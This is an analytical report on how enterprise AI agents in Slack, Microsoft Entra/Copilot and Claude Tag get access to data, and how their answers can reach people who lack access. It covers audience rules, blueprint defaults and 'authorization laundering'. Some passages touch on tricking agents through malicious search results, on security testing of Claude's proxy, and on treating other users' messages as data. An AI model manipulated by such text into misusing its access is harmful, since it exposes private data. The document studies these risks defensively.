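Microsoft also offers a broader service, Agent 365, for keeping track of an organisation's agents. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in it since its launch in May 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Its registry records what each connected agent is, where it was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, administrators can also see what people asked the agent to do and whether it succeeded.

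The list of tools supplies some of the information missing from Slack's approval request. An administrator who checks the registry could notice that an agent that used to read only channels now has a web search tool, though the agent may have been using it for weeks by then.

The registry can include agents from outside Microsoft. Once an administrator connects a supported outside platform, Agent 365 copies in the agents built there, with no changes to their code. These agents also get Entra identities automatically. Microsoft is adding this for platforms from Salesforce, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expects to finish in December 2026.

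Microsoft (2026) argues that firms need a central view of their agents because agents are multiplying faster than anyone can follow. Without one, it warns, agents risk becoming "shadow IT", technology that staff use without the IT department's knowledge, on an unprecedented scale. This is a sound argument for visibility, since nobody can review an agent they don't know about. But the figure of 50 million is a count of registrations, not reviews, and many of those records may have reached the registry without an administrator making a decision about the specific agent. Microsoft itself lists "who owns each agent" among the questions such numbers raise.

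### Who may create agent blueprints

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that ordinary users would be able to create agent blueprints, the templates from which an organisation makes agent identities. Previously, only administrators and people with a special role, such as Agent ID Developer, could create blueprints. The rollout began on 4 November, and Microsoft expected to complete it by the end of the month.

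Administrators can use a setting in Entra to stop users from creating agent blueprints, but the default, "Yes", allows it, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). If his firm hasn't changed the setting, Carl can now create a blueprint and identities from it. The rules for creating agents in Foundry have not changed.

Microsoft appears to have made the change to treat agents the same way as apps. By default, all users can register applications in Entra and manage the ones they create, and the Microsoft specialist Carius notes in *Entra ID Agent Blueprint* that the new default for agents is the same. The change also fits Microsoft's wish for every agent to have an identity that administrators can see, because people who can't create an agent identity may be tempted to run their agent with their own account or an old app registration.

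Administrators objected strongly. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomes the new control but calls the decision to turn it on by default bewildering and "absolutely not OK". Redmond sees the decision as part of Microsoft's habit of putting its product plans ahead of its customers' choices. Microsoft published its notice on 13 October, so administrators had about three weeks to see it and respond.

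Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026) raises more technical objections. Blueprints have a separate switch from app registration, so stopping ordinary users from registering apps doesn't stop them from creating agent blueprints. Many firms have already restricted app registration, and their administrators might assume that this covers agents. Turning off the blueprint switch later doesn't remove existing blueprints, just as restricting a Slack app doesn't uninstall it.

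Creating a blueprint doesn't let Carl read the firm's messages, because a Privileged Role Administrator would still have to grant an application permission such as *ChannelMessage.Read.All*. This consent, described above, is the more important safeguard.

The greater risk comes after that consent, because a permission granted to a blueprint passes to every agent identity made from it. Suppose an administrator approves Carl's blueprint for an agent that takes meeting notes. If Carl later uses it to make a second agent that looks for sales leads, that agent gets the same access, even though the administrator reviewed only the first. The blueprint also holds the credentials that its agents use to get tokens, so anyone who stole them might be able to act as any of the agents.

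Carius adds that agents and blueprints can work across tenants, so an attacker could create an agent in one organisation and invite people in another to accept it.

On the same day that Microsoft made it easier for employees to create agents, it tightened a rule on how blueprints create them. Until then, a blueprint's record in a tenant automatically had permission to create up to 250 agent identities. An administrator who wanted to stop it had to disable or remove the record, according to an older Microsoft description. Now an administrator has to grant that permission explicitly. Nair (2026) warns in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation* that agents that relied on getting it automatically may fail with an error.

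Carius would have preferred Microsoft to copy each firm's existing choice about app registrations to the new setting. This seems better than a single default for everyone, because firms that had already stopped staff from registering apps wouldn't have had to refuse again for agents, and those that allow it would have had the same policy for both.

People will still want agents after the setting is turned off, so Carius advises firms to set up a way for staff to request one, and suggests that the person who asks shouldn't become the agent's owner. Firms should also check for existing blueprints, since in at least one tenant Carius saw a user create an agent on 28 October, a week before the official start. If an administrator asks such a user to remove the agent, Carius expects the user to reply that nobody had forbidden it.

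## Agents that search with one person's permissions

Even if Erin approves an agent and grants it every history scope, its bot can read only the channels it belongs to. This limit suits a note-taking app, which people invite to the conversations they want notes on. An agent that answers questions needs to search more widely, because the person asking often doesn't know which channel contains the answer.

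### Why channel membership isn't enough

Suppose Ana asks an agent in #general what discount the firm offered a client last spring. The sales staff agreed on it in #sales, a public channel that the agent's bot hasn't joined. Ana could open #sales herself, but the bot can't, so it has to answer from whatever people mentioned in #general.

The bot could join every public channel. If the firm has 200 of them, fetching only the newest page of messages from each takes 200 requests, or four minutes at 50 requests a minute. The messages about the discount may be months older than that. The agent would also have to run thousands of messages through its language model to find the two or three that matter. The bot still couldn't add itself to private channels.

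Many companies solved this by copying a customer's channels in advance into an index on their own servers, which their products could search almost instantly. But the index also has to record who may read what. If Ana removes somebody from #reorg at noon and the index next updates at midnight, that person can still find #reorg's messages through the product for another 12 hours.

Slack's alternative is the Real-time Search API, which lets an app search messages in place, using the asker's current access. In *Agent context management*, Slack tells developers to use it when an agent needs context from across the workspace. Slack made the API generally available in February 2026. By then, more than 50 partners had built bots with it or with Slack's MCP server, and use of the two had grown 25-fold in four months, according to The AI Economy's *Slack Gives Developers Live Access to Team Data for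 AI Agents*. Those are Slack's own figures, and the growth figure has no stated baseline.

### How Real-time Search works

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* lists six scopes, three of which work only with a user token:

| Scope | What the app can search | Token |
|---|---|---|
| *search:read.public* | messages in public channels | bot or user |
| *search:read.private* | messages in private channels | user |
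| *search:read.mpim* | group direct messages | user |
| *search:read.im* | direct messages | user |
| *search:read.files* | files, in the types of channel that the other scopes cover | bot or user |
| *search:read.users* | people in the workspace | bot or user |

Only the first scope is required. An earlier version of the search method had a single *search:read* scope, which Slack split up to give more control over what AI apps can access.

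Before an app can search a user's private conversations, someone has to install it with the relevant scope, and the user has to grant it access. Slack's guide assumes that an administrator installs the app, but under a workspace's default settings any member can. Each user decides separately and can change their mind later. Only the person searching has to agree, so the app can search what other people wrote in those conversations without asking them.

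An app that uses its bot token also needs an action token, a string that Slack sends with a message addressed to the app. Ana's question about the discount would go through these steps:

1. Ana mentions the agent in #general and types her question.
2. Slack notifies the app's server of the message and includes an action token.
3. The server sends Slack a search request with the question, the bot token and the action token.
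4. Slack returns up to 20 results. If the app asks for context, the top results come with the messages just before and after them.
5. The server passes the results to its language model, which writes an answer. The app posts it in #general, ideally with links to the original messages.

The action token ties each search to something a person wrote, so a bot can't start a search by itself. An app with a user token doesn't need an action token. An agent that prepares a report overnight therefore has to search with somebody's user token, although Slack otherwise recommends bot tokens for scheduled work.

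Slack also limits how much an app can collect this way. Slack's *assistant.search.context method* sets a limit of about ten searches a minute for each user, plus a daily limit. An app can read the rest of a thread it has found by using the ordinary history methods with the user's token, but only five times a minute and 100 messages at a time. An app that requests history scopes for this purpose shouldn't also subscribe to its users' live messages.

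The quality of the results depends on the customer's Slack plan. On plans that include Slack's AI search, a search can find messages on the same topic even if they share no words with the question. On other plans the search only matches keywords, so a search for "profit" won't find a message about "revenue".

### What an app may keep

Slack's guide forbids developers to store or copy anything the search returns. But Slack's terms of service (2025), which took effect on 10 October, let an outside developer cache results briefly if the app needs this to work, or keep them if the law requires it, after which the developer must delete them. The terms take precedence over the guide where the two conflict, so brief caching is allowed. Slack (2025) said when it announced the new wording that these storage rules apply only to third parties, so a firm may keep the results its in-house app finds.

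Slack cannot check what a developer's server has deleted, but the ban gives customers a rule they can hold the developer to. It also makes it harder for a company to sell a product built openly on a permanent copy of customers' messages.

The person's permissions limit what the agent can search, but not who can read its answer. If the agent finds a discount in #sales and posts it in #general, it stays there like any other message, for as long as the firm keeps its history.

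### The same permissions through the MCP server

Slack's MCP server gives language models tools for tasks such as searching messages, reading a channel or posting. Hernandez (2026) explains in *Building Context-Aware Slack Agents with MCP Server and Real-time Search (RTS) API* that the server's search tools run on Real-time Search. They need the same search scopes as Real-time Search. Every tool uses a user token, so if Carl asks Claude about the discount, Claude can search only what Carl could find himself.

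The server also includes a tool that fetches a channel's complete message history, at 50 or more requests a minute, if the user has granted the history scopes. Other tools create channels, upload files and send messages to any type of conversation. An agent that can both search and post is more exposed to malicious text in its search results.

When Carl asks his question in Claude's own window, only he sees the answer. If he then tells Claude to share it in #general, everyone in that channel can read it.

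### Who can read the answer

Searching with Ana's permissions ensures she doesn't learn anything she couldn't have looked up. That is enough when only she reads the answer. In a channel, other people read it too, and some may have less access than she does.

A stricter rule covers them. Let A be the audience, everyone who can read the place where the agent posts, and let R(s) be everyone who can read source s. An answer is safe to post only if

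A ⊆ R(s) for every source s that the agent used.

Everyone who can read the answer must already be able to read every source the agent used. An ordinary permission check establishes only that the asker can read each source. The sources should include every search result the language model received, even if the answer links to only two, because any of the others could have influenced what it wrote.

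Slack doesn't test each answer against this rule. Instead, it limits the search according to where the question came from:

- A search from a public channel covers only public channels, even if the user has allowed the app to search private ones.
- A search from a private channel or group direct message covers that conversation and the workspace's public channels.
- A search from a channel shared with another company covers only that channel.

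The table shows how these limits apply to Ana's questions, assuming she has let the app search her private conversations and the firm shares one channel with a client.

| Where Ana asks | Who can read the answer | What the app can search | Is the answer safe to post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #general | all 120 members, and Dana | public channels | for the members, yes; for Dana, only if she can open every source |
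| #reorg | Ana and Ben | #reorg and public channels | yes |
| the channel shared with the client | people at both companies | that channel | yes |
| a direct message to the app | Ana | everything she can open and has let the app search | yes |

An answer drawn from #reorg is safe to post there, whoever the members are, because everyone who can read the answer can also read its source. In the direct message, only Ana reads the answer, so her own permissions are the right limit. When the agent answers in #reorg, Slack keeps it from searching Ana's other private conversations, which Ben may not be in. This is sometimes stricter than necessary. If Ana and Ben also shared a second private channel, an answer drawn from it would be safe to post in #reorg, but the agent couldn't search it from there.

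#### Dana and the public channels

Dana, the contractor, can see only #general. When Ana asks the agent in #general about the discount, its search covers #sales because that channel is public, which means any full member can open it. The agent posts its answer in #general, where Dana reads what discount the firm gave its client.

Slack bars guests from using apps with its AI features, so Dana, a guest, can't ask the agent anything. But the rule doesn't stop her from reading the agent's answers in the channel she is already in.

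Slack leaves it to developers to check who can read an agent's answer. It instructs them in its guide not to expose messages or files to anyone who couldn't see them in Slack, and an agent that posts #sales material in front of Dana breaks that instruction. A developer could have the agent look up the members of #general before posting and send the answer to Ana privately if any of them are guests. A less careful developer would probably assume that results from public channels are safe to post in any public channel. Without such a check, Dana can most likely read the answer.

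Slack could close this gap by treating any channel with a guest in it like a channel shared with another company. The search would then cover only #general. That would be safe, but one contractor would make the agent nearly useless for the other 120 people there. Sending answers privately to the asker seems better in a channel like #general, although colleagues with the same question would have to ask it themselves.

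The audience can also change after the agent has posted. If an administrator adds another contractor to #general next month, that person can scroll back and read the answer. A check at the time of posting can't prevent this.

#### Searches that don't start in a channel

Slack's limits depend on identifying where a question came from. When a request uses a bot token, the action token links it to the message containing the question. A request made with a user token doesn't need an action token and may come from a program outside Slack, where there is no channel. The app can name a channel in the optional *context_channel_id* field, which narrows the search "when applicable".

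An app might leave that field out, search #reorg with Ana's user token and post the result in #general. Slack probably can't prevent this, because the search and the post are separate requests and Ana is allowed to make both. The note-taking app that summarised #reorg in #general had the same problem. Slack's terms of service forbid exposing private channel data to people without access to it, but again the developer's code has to enforce the rule.

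### How Copilot handles a mixed audience

Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, also uses the asker's permissions. Microsoft states that Copilot's access to data is "always scoped to the signed‑in user's permissions". If Carl asks Copilot in a private conversation about the reorganisation, it can't use the Reorg channel, because he can't open it.

People can also add Copilot to a group chat in Teams, a feature Microsoft introduced as a public preview. This feature comes closer to the audience rule than Slack does. Copilot searches with the asker's access and posts the answer automatically if everyone in the chat can open the sources, or if the answer comes from the web. Otherwise it shows the answer only to the asker, who decides whether to share it.

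Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are in a group chat with Copilot, and Ana asks when the sales team is moving to another floor. The answer is in a file that Carl can't open. Copilot first shows Ana a private preview of its response. If she approves it, all three see the answer. If she rejects it, they all see a message that Copilot couldn't share a response at this time.

This is more precise than limiting a search by channel type, because Copilot can use a private source when everyone present has access to it. In a case like Dana's, the asker would get a preview. It also lets Ana share something deliberately, as colleagues often do.

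The preview has its own weaknesses. Ana can approve an answer that contains Ben's words without asking him, and people who see many previews may start approving them without reading closely. An approved answer becomes part of the chat, which Copilot can draw on in later answers. Those answers could pass the check because Carl can open the chat, even though the information came from Reorg. After a rejection, Carl may see that Copilot couldn't share a response about a move and guess that Ana has access to plans he doesn't know about.

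As with Slack's guests, permission to ask questions is separate from the ability to read the answers. People without a Copilot licence can't ask Copilot questions in a chat, but they can read its answers to others.

### When the permissions themselves are too broad

Both companies filter results on the assumption that people should be able to see whatever they can open, but in many organisations they can open far more than anyone intended. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a SharePoint site (Microsoft's service for shared files) that contains sensitive personnel documents and is open to everyone in the firm. Nobody may have noticed while people had to find the site by hand, but Copilot can bring up the documents when someone asks a question that matches them.

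The filters all work as intended in this case. If somebody shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm in 2021 and forgot about it, Carl and everyone else who works there are in R(s) for that file. An answer based on it satisfies the audience rule in any channel without outsiders.

*Data Risk Report 2H 2025* (2025), from the security software company Concentric AI, found that close to 60% of the records that the company's customers shared across their whole organisation contained sensitive information. So did more than a third of the records shared through links that anyone could open.

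The most widely quoted figure in the report is that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The report also counts a little over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation, which would mean roughly 1,000 sensitive records for each interaction. People can't have read that many, so "accessed" probably includes records that Copilot processed in the background or could have reached. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) uses the broader phrase "has access to". The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Copilot showed somebody a file they shouldn't have seen.

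The software company ShareGate surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in the US, Canada and Europe, and 29% said that AI tools had brought up sensitive data that they should not have accessed (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence*). Yet 93% were confident that their controls could support responsible use of AI. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the confident respondents must also have reported such an incident.

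CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential SharePoint files.

All three companies sell products that address this problem, and Concentric AI's figures come only from its own customers, so the percentages may well be too high for firms in general. There is little doubt about the mechanism, however, because Microsoft itself describes it and offers scans that look for overshared files before Copilot finds them.

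Slack's public channels have a milder version of this problem. An agent can quote #sales to Carl when every permission is set correctly, but the people who posted there may not have expected him to read their messages.

### Slack's limits on bulk reading

On 29 May 2025, Slack announced Real-time Search and restricted the older way of reading messages. Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) presented the search interface, support for MCP, new terms of service and lower rate limits as one programme.

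Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new commercial apps outside the Marketplace to one request of 15 messages a minute. At that rate, a channel with 100,000 messages, not counting replies in threads, would take

100,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 6,667 requests = 6,667 minutes ≈ 4.6 days.

Other apps can read the same channel much faster:

| Type of app | Messages per request | Requests per minute | Time for 100,000 messages |
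|---|---|---|---|
| New commercial app outside the Marketplace | 15 | 1 | about 4 days and 15 hours |
| App reading history to supplement Real-time Search | 100 | 5 | 3 hours and 20 minutes, if no daily limit stops it |
| Marketplace app, at Slack's recommended request size | 200 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| App that a firm builds for itself | 1,000 | 50 | 2 minutes |

A product that indexes a whole workspace would need longer than 4.6 days. Slack counts requests separately for each method and workspace, according to its *Rate limits*, so the app gets one history request a minute across all of a customer's channels. Ten channels of this size would take more than six weeks. Thread replies need separate requests, also limited to one a minute. If 10,000 messages in one channel had started threads, collecting the replies would take nearly seven days.

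Existing installations are exempt from the lower limits but not from the new terms, which took effect for older apps on 30 June 2025. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) summarises the terms as banning bulk export, permanent copies and indexes, and the use of the data in large language models. The ban on use in language models is narrower than this suggests, because Slack forbids training a model on its data but designed Real-time Search to supply messages to models as context. The article adds that many customers had relied on outside apps to copy and index their messages.

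Some companies were affected immediately. Dust, which makes AI agents for businesses, stopped importing Slack data for new customers. It planned to split its app in two and worked with Slack to get a version into the Marketplace.

### Security and Slack's own products

Slack's stated reason is security. The history methods are meant for reading a comment or a thread, but an unreviewed app could use them to copy a company's conversations in bulk. Slack also argues that bulk copies undermine its access controls, "such as private channel membership". Someone who loses access to a channel can no longer find its messages through live search, but whether they can still find them through an outside index depends on how often and how carefully the developer updates it.

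These are good reasons. The theft of tokens from Drift's servers showed that one break-in at a supplier can affect hundreds of customers. If a supplier also kept a permanent copy of its customers' messages, a thief could take those too.

Glean, which makes a product that searches a company's many applications, objected that the change hurt customers. It planned to tell them that the new terms would make it harder to use their own data with their chosen AI product, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). McLaughlin and Palazzolo, in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*, report that the restriction applies even if the customer wants the outside company to store its messages. According to Deccan Herald's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data* (2025), their report also suggested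 that Salesforce, which owns Slack, wanted the data for its own new AI products. Salesforce replied that it was committed to handling customer data thoughtfully and transparently.

Slack's rules give the objection some support. The terms forbid using its interfaces to compete with Slack, although such clauses are common. More importantly, an outside company that can't build its own index has to rely on Slack's search, and the better kind of search works only if the customer pays for a plan with Slack's AI features. A rival's product therefore gets worse results for customers without that plan, and security doesn't explain the difference.

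The security argument also supports the slow rate limit for unreviewed commercial apps well, but it is weaker for the ban on permanent copies, which applies even to Marketplace apps that Slack has reviewed and to customers who have knowingly agreed to them. A firm can still index its own messages with an in-house app, but many customers bought Glean's product to avoid building one.

The exemption for in-house apps also leaves a gap in the security case. An employee who registers a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw as the firm's own app most likely gets the highest limit, up to 50,000 messages a minute, without any review by Slack. The new terms, which stop vendors from getting around the limits by telling each customer to set up a custom app for their product, don't prevent an employee from running an agent that nobody at Slack, and perhaps nobody else at the firm, has examined.

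## Agents with accounts of their own

Using the asker's permissions works as long as each request comes from one person. But suppose Ana asks an agent in a channel why some invoices show the wrong discount. An hour later, Ben corrects the agent in the same thread, Carl adds a question, and the agent keeps working after all three have logged off. If it uses Ana's permissions throughout, Ben and Carl are steering software that can open Ana's files. If it switches to the permissions of whoever wrote last, it may lose access to something it needs halfway through the job, and it has no active user to switch to after everyone logs off.

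Some companies now give agents their own accounts, so an administrator decides in advance what the agent can access. In Anthropic's version, the agent's access depends on the channel. Microsoft gives the agent an identity in the organisation's directory and, optionally, a user account much like an employee's.

### How Claude Tag gets its access

Claude Tag puts Anthropic's Claude model into Slack, where people give it work by mentioning it in a channel. Anthropic released it as a beta on 23 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag*, it can schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project for hours or days. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that it doesn't act as the user in channels because, when three engineers and a product manager are debugging something together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones.

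Claude has its own account in each system. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account everywhere else.

Administrators group this access into bundles. A bundle can contain connectors (services with the credentials for using them), code repositories, permitted web addresses and instructions. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* describes three levels at which an administrator can attach one: all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. The channel's access, C, is the union of all three:

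C = B(Slack) ∪ B(workspace) ∪ B(channel)

Attaching a narrow bundle to a channel doesn't remove any access the channel already has. If the whole workspace has access to every repository, a channel with a bundle that lists only one can still use them all. But if two bundles hold credentials for the same service, Claude uses those from the bundle attached at the narrowest level. A firm can use this to give Claude read-only access to its data warehouse in most channels and write access in the data team's private channel.

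Each private channel has a separate identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. In a one-to-one direct message, Claude instead runs on the person's own Claude account with their own connectors.

#### Keeping the keys away from the model

Suppose Ben asks Claude how many invoices went out last week, and the answer is in the data warehouse. Anthropic describes a request path that works like this:

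1. Claude starts work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that thread. The sandbox doesn't contain the warehouse credential.
2. Claude sends a request towards the warehouse.
3. The request reaches Agent Proxy, a gateway between the sandbox and the outside world. The proxy blocks any request that the organisation's rules and network settings don't allow.
4. The proxy takes the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it to the request.
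5. The warehouse recognises Claude's service account and returns the figure, which Claude posts in the thread.

The model never has the key, so nobody can trick it into revealing one, but somebody might still trick it into using the access the key provides. GitHub requests go through a separate proxy, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside these rules.

Pluto Security, which sells security software for workplaces that use AI, tested the proxy by asking Claude to contact a website that wasn't on the permitted list. The proxy blocked the connection, and Anthropic's log recorded the blocked request with the Slack user and thread it came from.

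#### Who can ask

By default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can give it work, even without a Claude account. Companies can restrict this to people in their Claude organisation or, on the Enterprise plan, to certain roles. Anthropic doesn't offer a list of permitted people for a single channel, so channel membership remains the main way to control who can give Claude work there.

By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a guest, so Dana's presence would keep it silent in #general. An administrator can change this, but even the most permissive setting doesn't let Claude search the workspace while a guest is in the channel. This restriction prevents Dana from reading an answer drawn from #sales, but it also prevents the other 120 people in #general from using Claude to search the workspace there.

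### Carl and the billing code

Ana, Ben and Carl are in a private channel called #billing. The firm keeps its code in four GitHub repositories, and Erin has attached two of them to the channel:

| Repository | Attached to #billing | Ana can open it | Carl can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | yes | yes | no |
| prices | yes | yes | yes |
| payroll | no | yes | no |
| sales-tools | no | no | yes |

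Carl can't open the billing repository on GitHub. He asks Claude in #billing why a customer paid twice. Claude reads the billing code with its own account and explains the error to him.

Anthropic intends this result. Its post says that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow. The company calls the arrangement "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work on their own and serve several people at once.

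#### Anthropic's defence

The case for giving agents their own accounts is partly practical. Administrators configure access once, and the agent has the same access whoever makes the request, so Ben can take over a task from Ana without the agent losing access to anything.

Anthropic also argues that a shared channel can't become "a side door into someone's private documents" if the agent uses nobody's personal credentials. In the example, if Claude had used Ana's permissions because she started the thread, Carl might have been able to get it to open the payroll repository. Because Claude uses the channel's own access instead, he can reach the billing code through it but not the payroll code.

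Administrators can also limit each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. Erin would then attach only the prices repository to #billing, which would prevent Carl's case. But Ana and Ben would lose Claude's help with the billing code, which is probably why they wanted it in the channel, and Erin would have to reconsider the list whenever somebody joined. This approach also conflicts with Anthropic's other advice, that the teams that get the most from Claude give it "generous access from the start".

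#### What security researchers object to

Dern (2026) argues in *Claude Tag* that inviting someone to a Slack channel now also gives them access to what Claude can reach from that channel. In Dern's example, a marketer joins a private channel for a product launch. She has never had access to the company's data warehouse, but she asks Claude how many large customers signed up last week and gets the number. She could also ask it to read the source code of the checkout service, including any keys programmers had left in it. She still has this access after the launch is over and the channel goes quiet.

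This is the most convincing objection, because the person who sends the invitation may have no authority over the warehouse. Ana can add a colleague to #billing without asking Erin. She will probably think much more about whether the colleague should read the channel's messages than about which repositories Claude can open there.

People can join a public channel without an invitation. Anthropic warns administrators that anyone who joins can use whatever administrators have attached to the channel, and advises them to keep powerful credentials in private channels. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then give it the bundle's access by changing its name to match.

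In *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), the security company Tenable found no mapping from the Slack user who mentions Claude to what that person may access in the connected service. Tenable reported its findings to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic explained the design the same day, and later said it had passed Tenable's comments about setup to the product team. Tenable also credits the model with a benefit, which is that Claude can write only where an administrator has allowed it to, so a user with broad permissions elsewhere can't bring them into the channel.

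The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls the problem "authorization laundering" and gives a more worrying example, in which a product manager gets Claude to reverse a software release they couldn't reverse themselves. Zenity describes a developer who gets Claude to analyse a repository they can't open. According to Curity's *AI Agent Access Control*, the underlying fault is that an administrator's decision stays in force until somebody changes it, with no check at the time of each request on whether that user should be allowed that action.

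Most of these critics sell access-control products, and Dern's article ends by recommending one. Their description of the mechanism is still accurate, since it matches Anthropic's own documentation. The problem is narrowed by Pluto Security's tests, in which Claude wouldn't read a private Slack channel for someone outside it, even when Claude was a member. So Carl most likely can't use Claude to read #reorg, though he can still use #billing to reach the billing code.

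The setup process makes matters somewhat worse. Pluto Security found that the dialog for linking a workspace defaulted to "Whole workspace (Recommended)" and that the single-channel option was less obvious, so an administrator in a hurry is likely to choose the wider one.

### Requiring both permissions

The Cloud Security Alliance proposes checking the asker's own permissions as well as the channel's. In June, Anthropic announced plans to offer such a check as an option for organisations with more complex rules about who may see what. Its current documentation says that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked", so the option most likely isn't available yet.

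If U is what the asker can open, the three possible rules give these results in #billing:

| Rule | Access | Carl asks | Ana asks | A scheduled job runs at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as the asker | U | prices, sales-tools | billing, prices, payroll | whatever the person whose token it uses can open |
| Use the channel's access | C | billing, prices | billing, prices | billing, prices |
| Both must allow | C ∩ U | prices | billing, prices | nothing, unless the firm decides whose permissions count |

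Under the both-must-allow rule, Claude refuses to read the billing code for Carl. Unlike the act-as-the-asker rule, this rule also keeps Ana's payroll repository out of the channel.

The rule works best for actions. If the product manager has no right to reverse a release, Claude won't do it for them, and it doesn't matter who else is in the channel. Reading is harder to control. Ana can ask why the customer paid twice, Claude can read the billing code because both permissions allow it, and Carl can read the answer in the thread. The rule tests the person who asks, while the earlier audience rule tests everyone who can read the reply. To satisfy both, Claude could use only

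C ∩ U(Ana) ∩ U(Ben) ∩ U(Carl)

which can't include more than the prices repository. This is the least-privileged-member advice again, except that the software would work out the limit afresh for each request.

Scheduled jobs are the other difficulty, because no one is making a request when they run. The firm could use the permissions of whoever created the job, but the job would then depend on that person's account, which is one of the problems agent accounts are supposed to solve.

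A both-must-allow check also has to connect Carl's Slack account to his accounts in GitHub, the warehouse and every other service. Some people have no account in a service. A support worker without a warehouse account, who now gets simple figures from the warehouse through Claude, would get nothing, even if the firm was happy to share them. The rule therefore seems right for changes to important systems and for sensitive repositories, but too strict as a general default. Anthropic also plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. That would suit the release example if the approver had to be someone allowed to reverse a release.

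### Microsoft's agent identities and agent users

Microsoft's system, Entra Agent ID, attaches access to the agent and not to a channel. It has three main parts:

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | the template that holds the credentials and the permissions common to a type of agent |
| Agent identity | one agent's own account, similar to an app's |
| Agent user | an optional user account paired with one agent identity |

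Microsoft created agent identities because ordinary app registrations are designed for long-lived programs with known owners, but an automated process may create and delete agents thousands of times a day. A separate type of account also lets administrators apply policies to all agents at once.

An agent identity is enough for an agent that only fetches data. But it can't have a mailbox, join a Teams chat as a participant or appear in the organisation chart, because Microsoft 365 reserves these for users. Microsoft's *Entra Agent Users* explains that the agent user exists to fill this gap:

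| An agent user can have | An agent user can't have |
|---|---|
| a mailbox, a calendar and file storage | a password, a passkey or a second sign-in factor |
| a presence in Teams, where people can mention it | powerful administrator roles, such as Global Administrator |
| Microsoft 365 licences | membership of groups that confer administrator roles |
| a human manager in the organisation chart | a different parent identity from the one it started with |

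An agent's mailbox and Teams account require licences, just as an employee's do. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the mailbox and storage are usually ready within 15 minutes after an administrator assigns the licences, but can take up to 24 hours.

Microsoft says that agent identities can hold only "lower privileged roles", but the roles it permits include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator. An agent that manages a firm's email system could do a great deal of damage, even without being a Global Administrator.

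#### How an agent signs in without a password

An agent user gets its token through a series of exchanges that involve no person, although an administrator must first consent to the permissions. The blueprint authenticates to Entra with its credential and receives a token. The agent identity uses that token to obtain one of its own. It then sends Entra both tokens and specifies the agent user, and Entra issues a token for that user.

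The final token carries delegated permissions, even though no human has signed in. The formula for delegated access, G ∩ U, therefore applies, where U is the agent user's own rights. Suppose the firm makes an agent user called Notes, adds it to the team with the General channel and gives it permission to read channel messages. Notes can read General, but it can't read Reorg until somebody adds it there. Membership therefore limits Notes much as it limits a Slack bot, whereas it wouldn't if Notes used an application permission.

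An administrator can let the agent identity act only as Notes, or approve the permissions for the whole tenant. Tenant-wide consent would let that identity obtain tokens for every agent user in the organisation.

#### When the agent acts for somebody else

A Microsoft agent can also use the on-behalf-of flow to act with a person's rights. Microsoft recommends this flow for work that needs someone's own email or files, and the agent's own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring.

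Suppose Carl asks Notes about a billing specification that Notes can open but he can't. Notes can't read the file using Carl's permissions, but it can using its own account, and Carl then gets his answer just as he did in Slack. Microsoft's system supports both, so the result depends on how the developer built the agent. Microsoft advises developers to use the agent's own account, called the agent user, "primarily for resource access" where one exists, which makes it more likely that users will get answers from files they can't open.

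A developer could apply the both-must-allow rule here by having the agent check the caller's access before it opens a file with its own account. Entra's tokens let the agent identify the caller reliably, but the developer has to write the access check.

Agent users also suit only some agents. If a company's 100,000 employees each ran seven agent sessions at once, giving every session its own user account would require 700,000 directory entries, well over the usual limit. Microsoft's notes recommend keeping these accounts for long-running agents and using something lighter for short sessions.

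### Combining shared and personal access

An agent with only its own accounts can't see Carl's calendar or a plan in Ana's personal files. Two products now combine the agent's access with that of the person asking, in opposite ways.

#### Personal connectors in Claude Tag

Since September 2026, Claude has been able to use a person's own connectors for a request they make in a channel. *Claude Tag*, a page on an independent notes site, dates the announcement to 24 September and retells Anthropic's example, in which a user named Priya asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with the code her team has released. Claude reads the code through the channel's GitHub connection and the plan through Priya's Drive connection, then posts what the team has finished and what remains.

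Claude first shows Priya a prompt that only she can see. She can allow Claude to use her connectors, allow it only if she reviews every result before Claude posts it, or refuse. The permission covers only her own requests. Anthropic says that if Ben writes in the same thread, his requests run with the channel's access, and Claude treats his messages as information about Priya's task, not as instructions. Scheduled jobs never use anyone's personal connectors.

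If P is what Priya's connectors can open, Claude's reach for her request is

C ∪ P

whereas the both-must-allow rule would give it C ∩ U. Personal connectors add to what the channel can reach and remove nothing, so Carl can still get at the billing code. Anthropic confirms that Claude can summarise a document for someone who couldn't open it, if a connector in the channel can.

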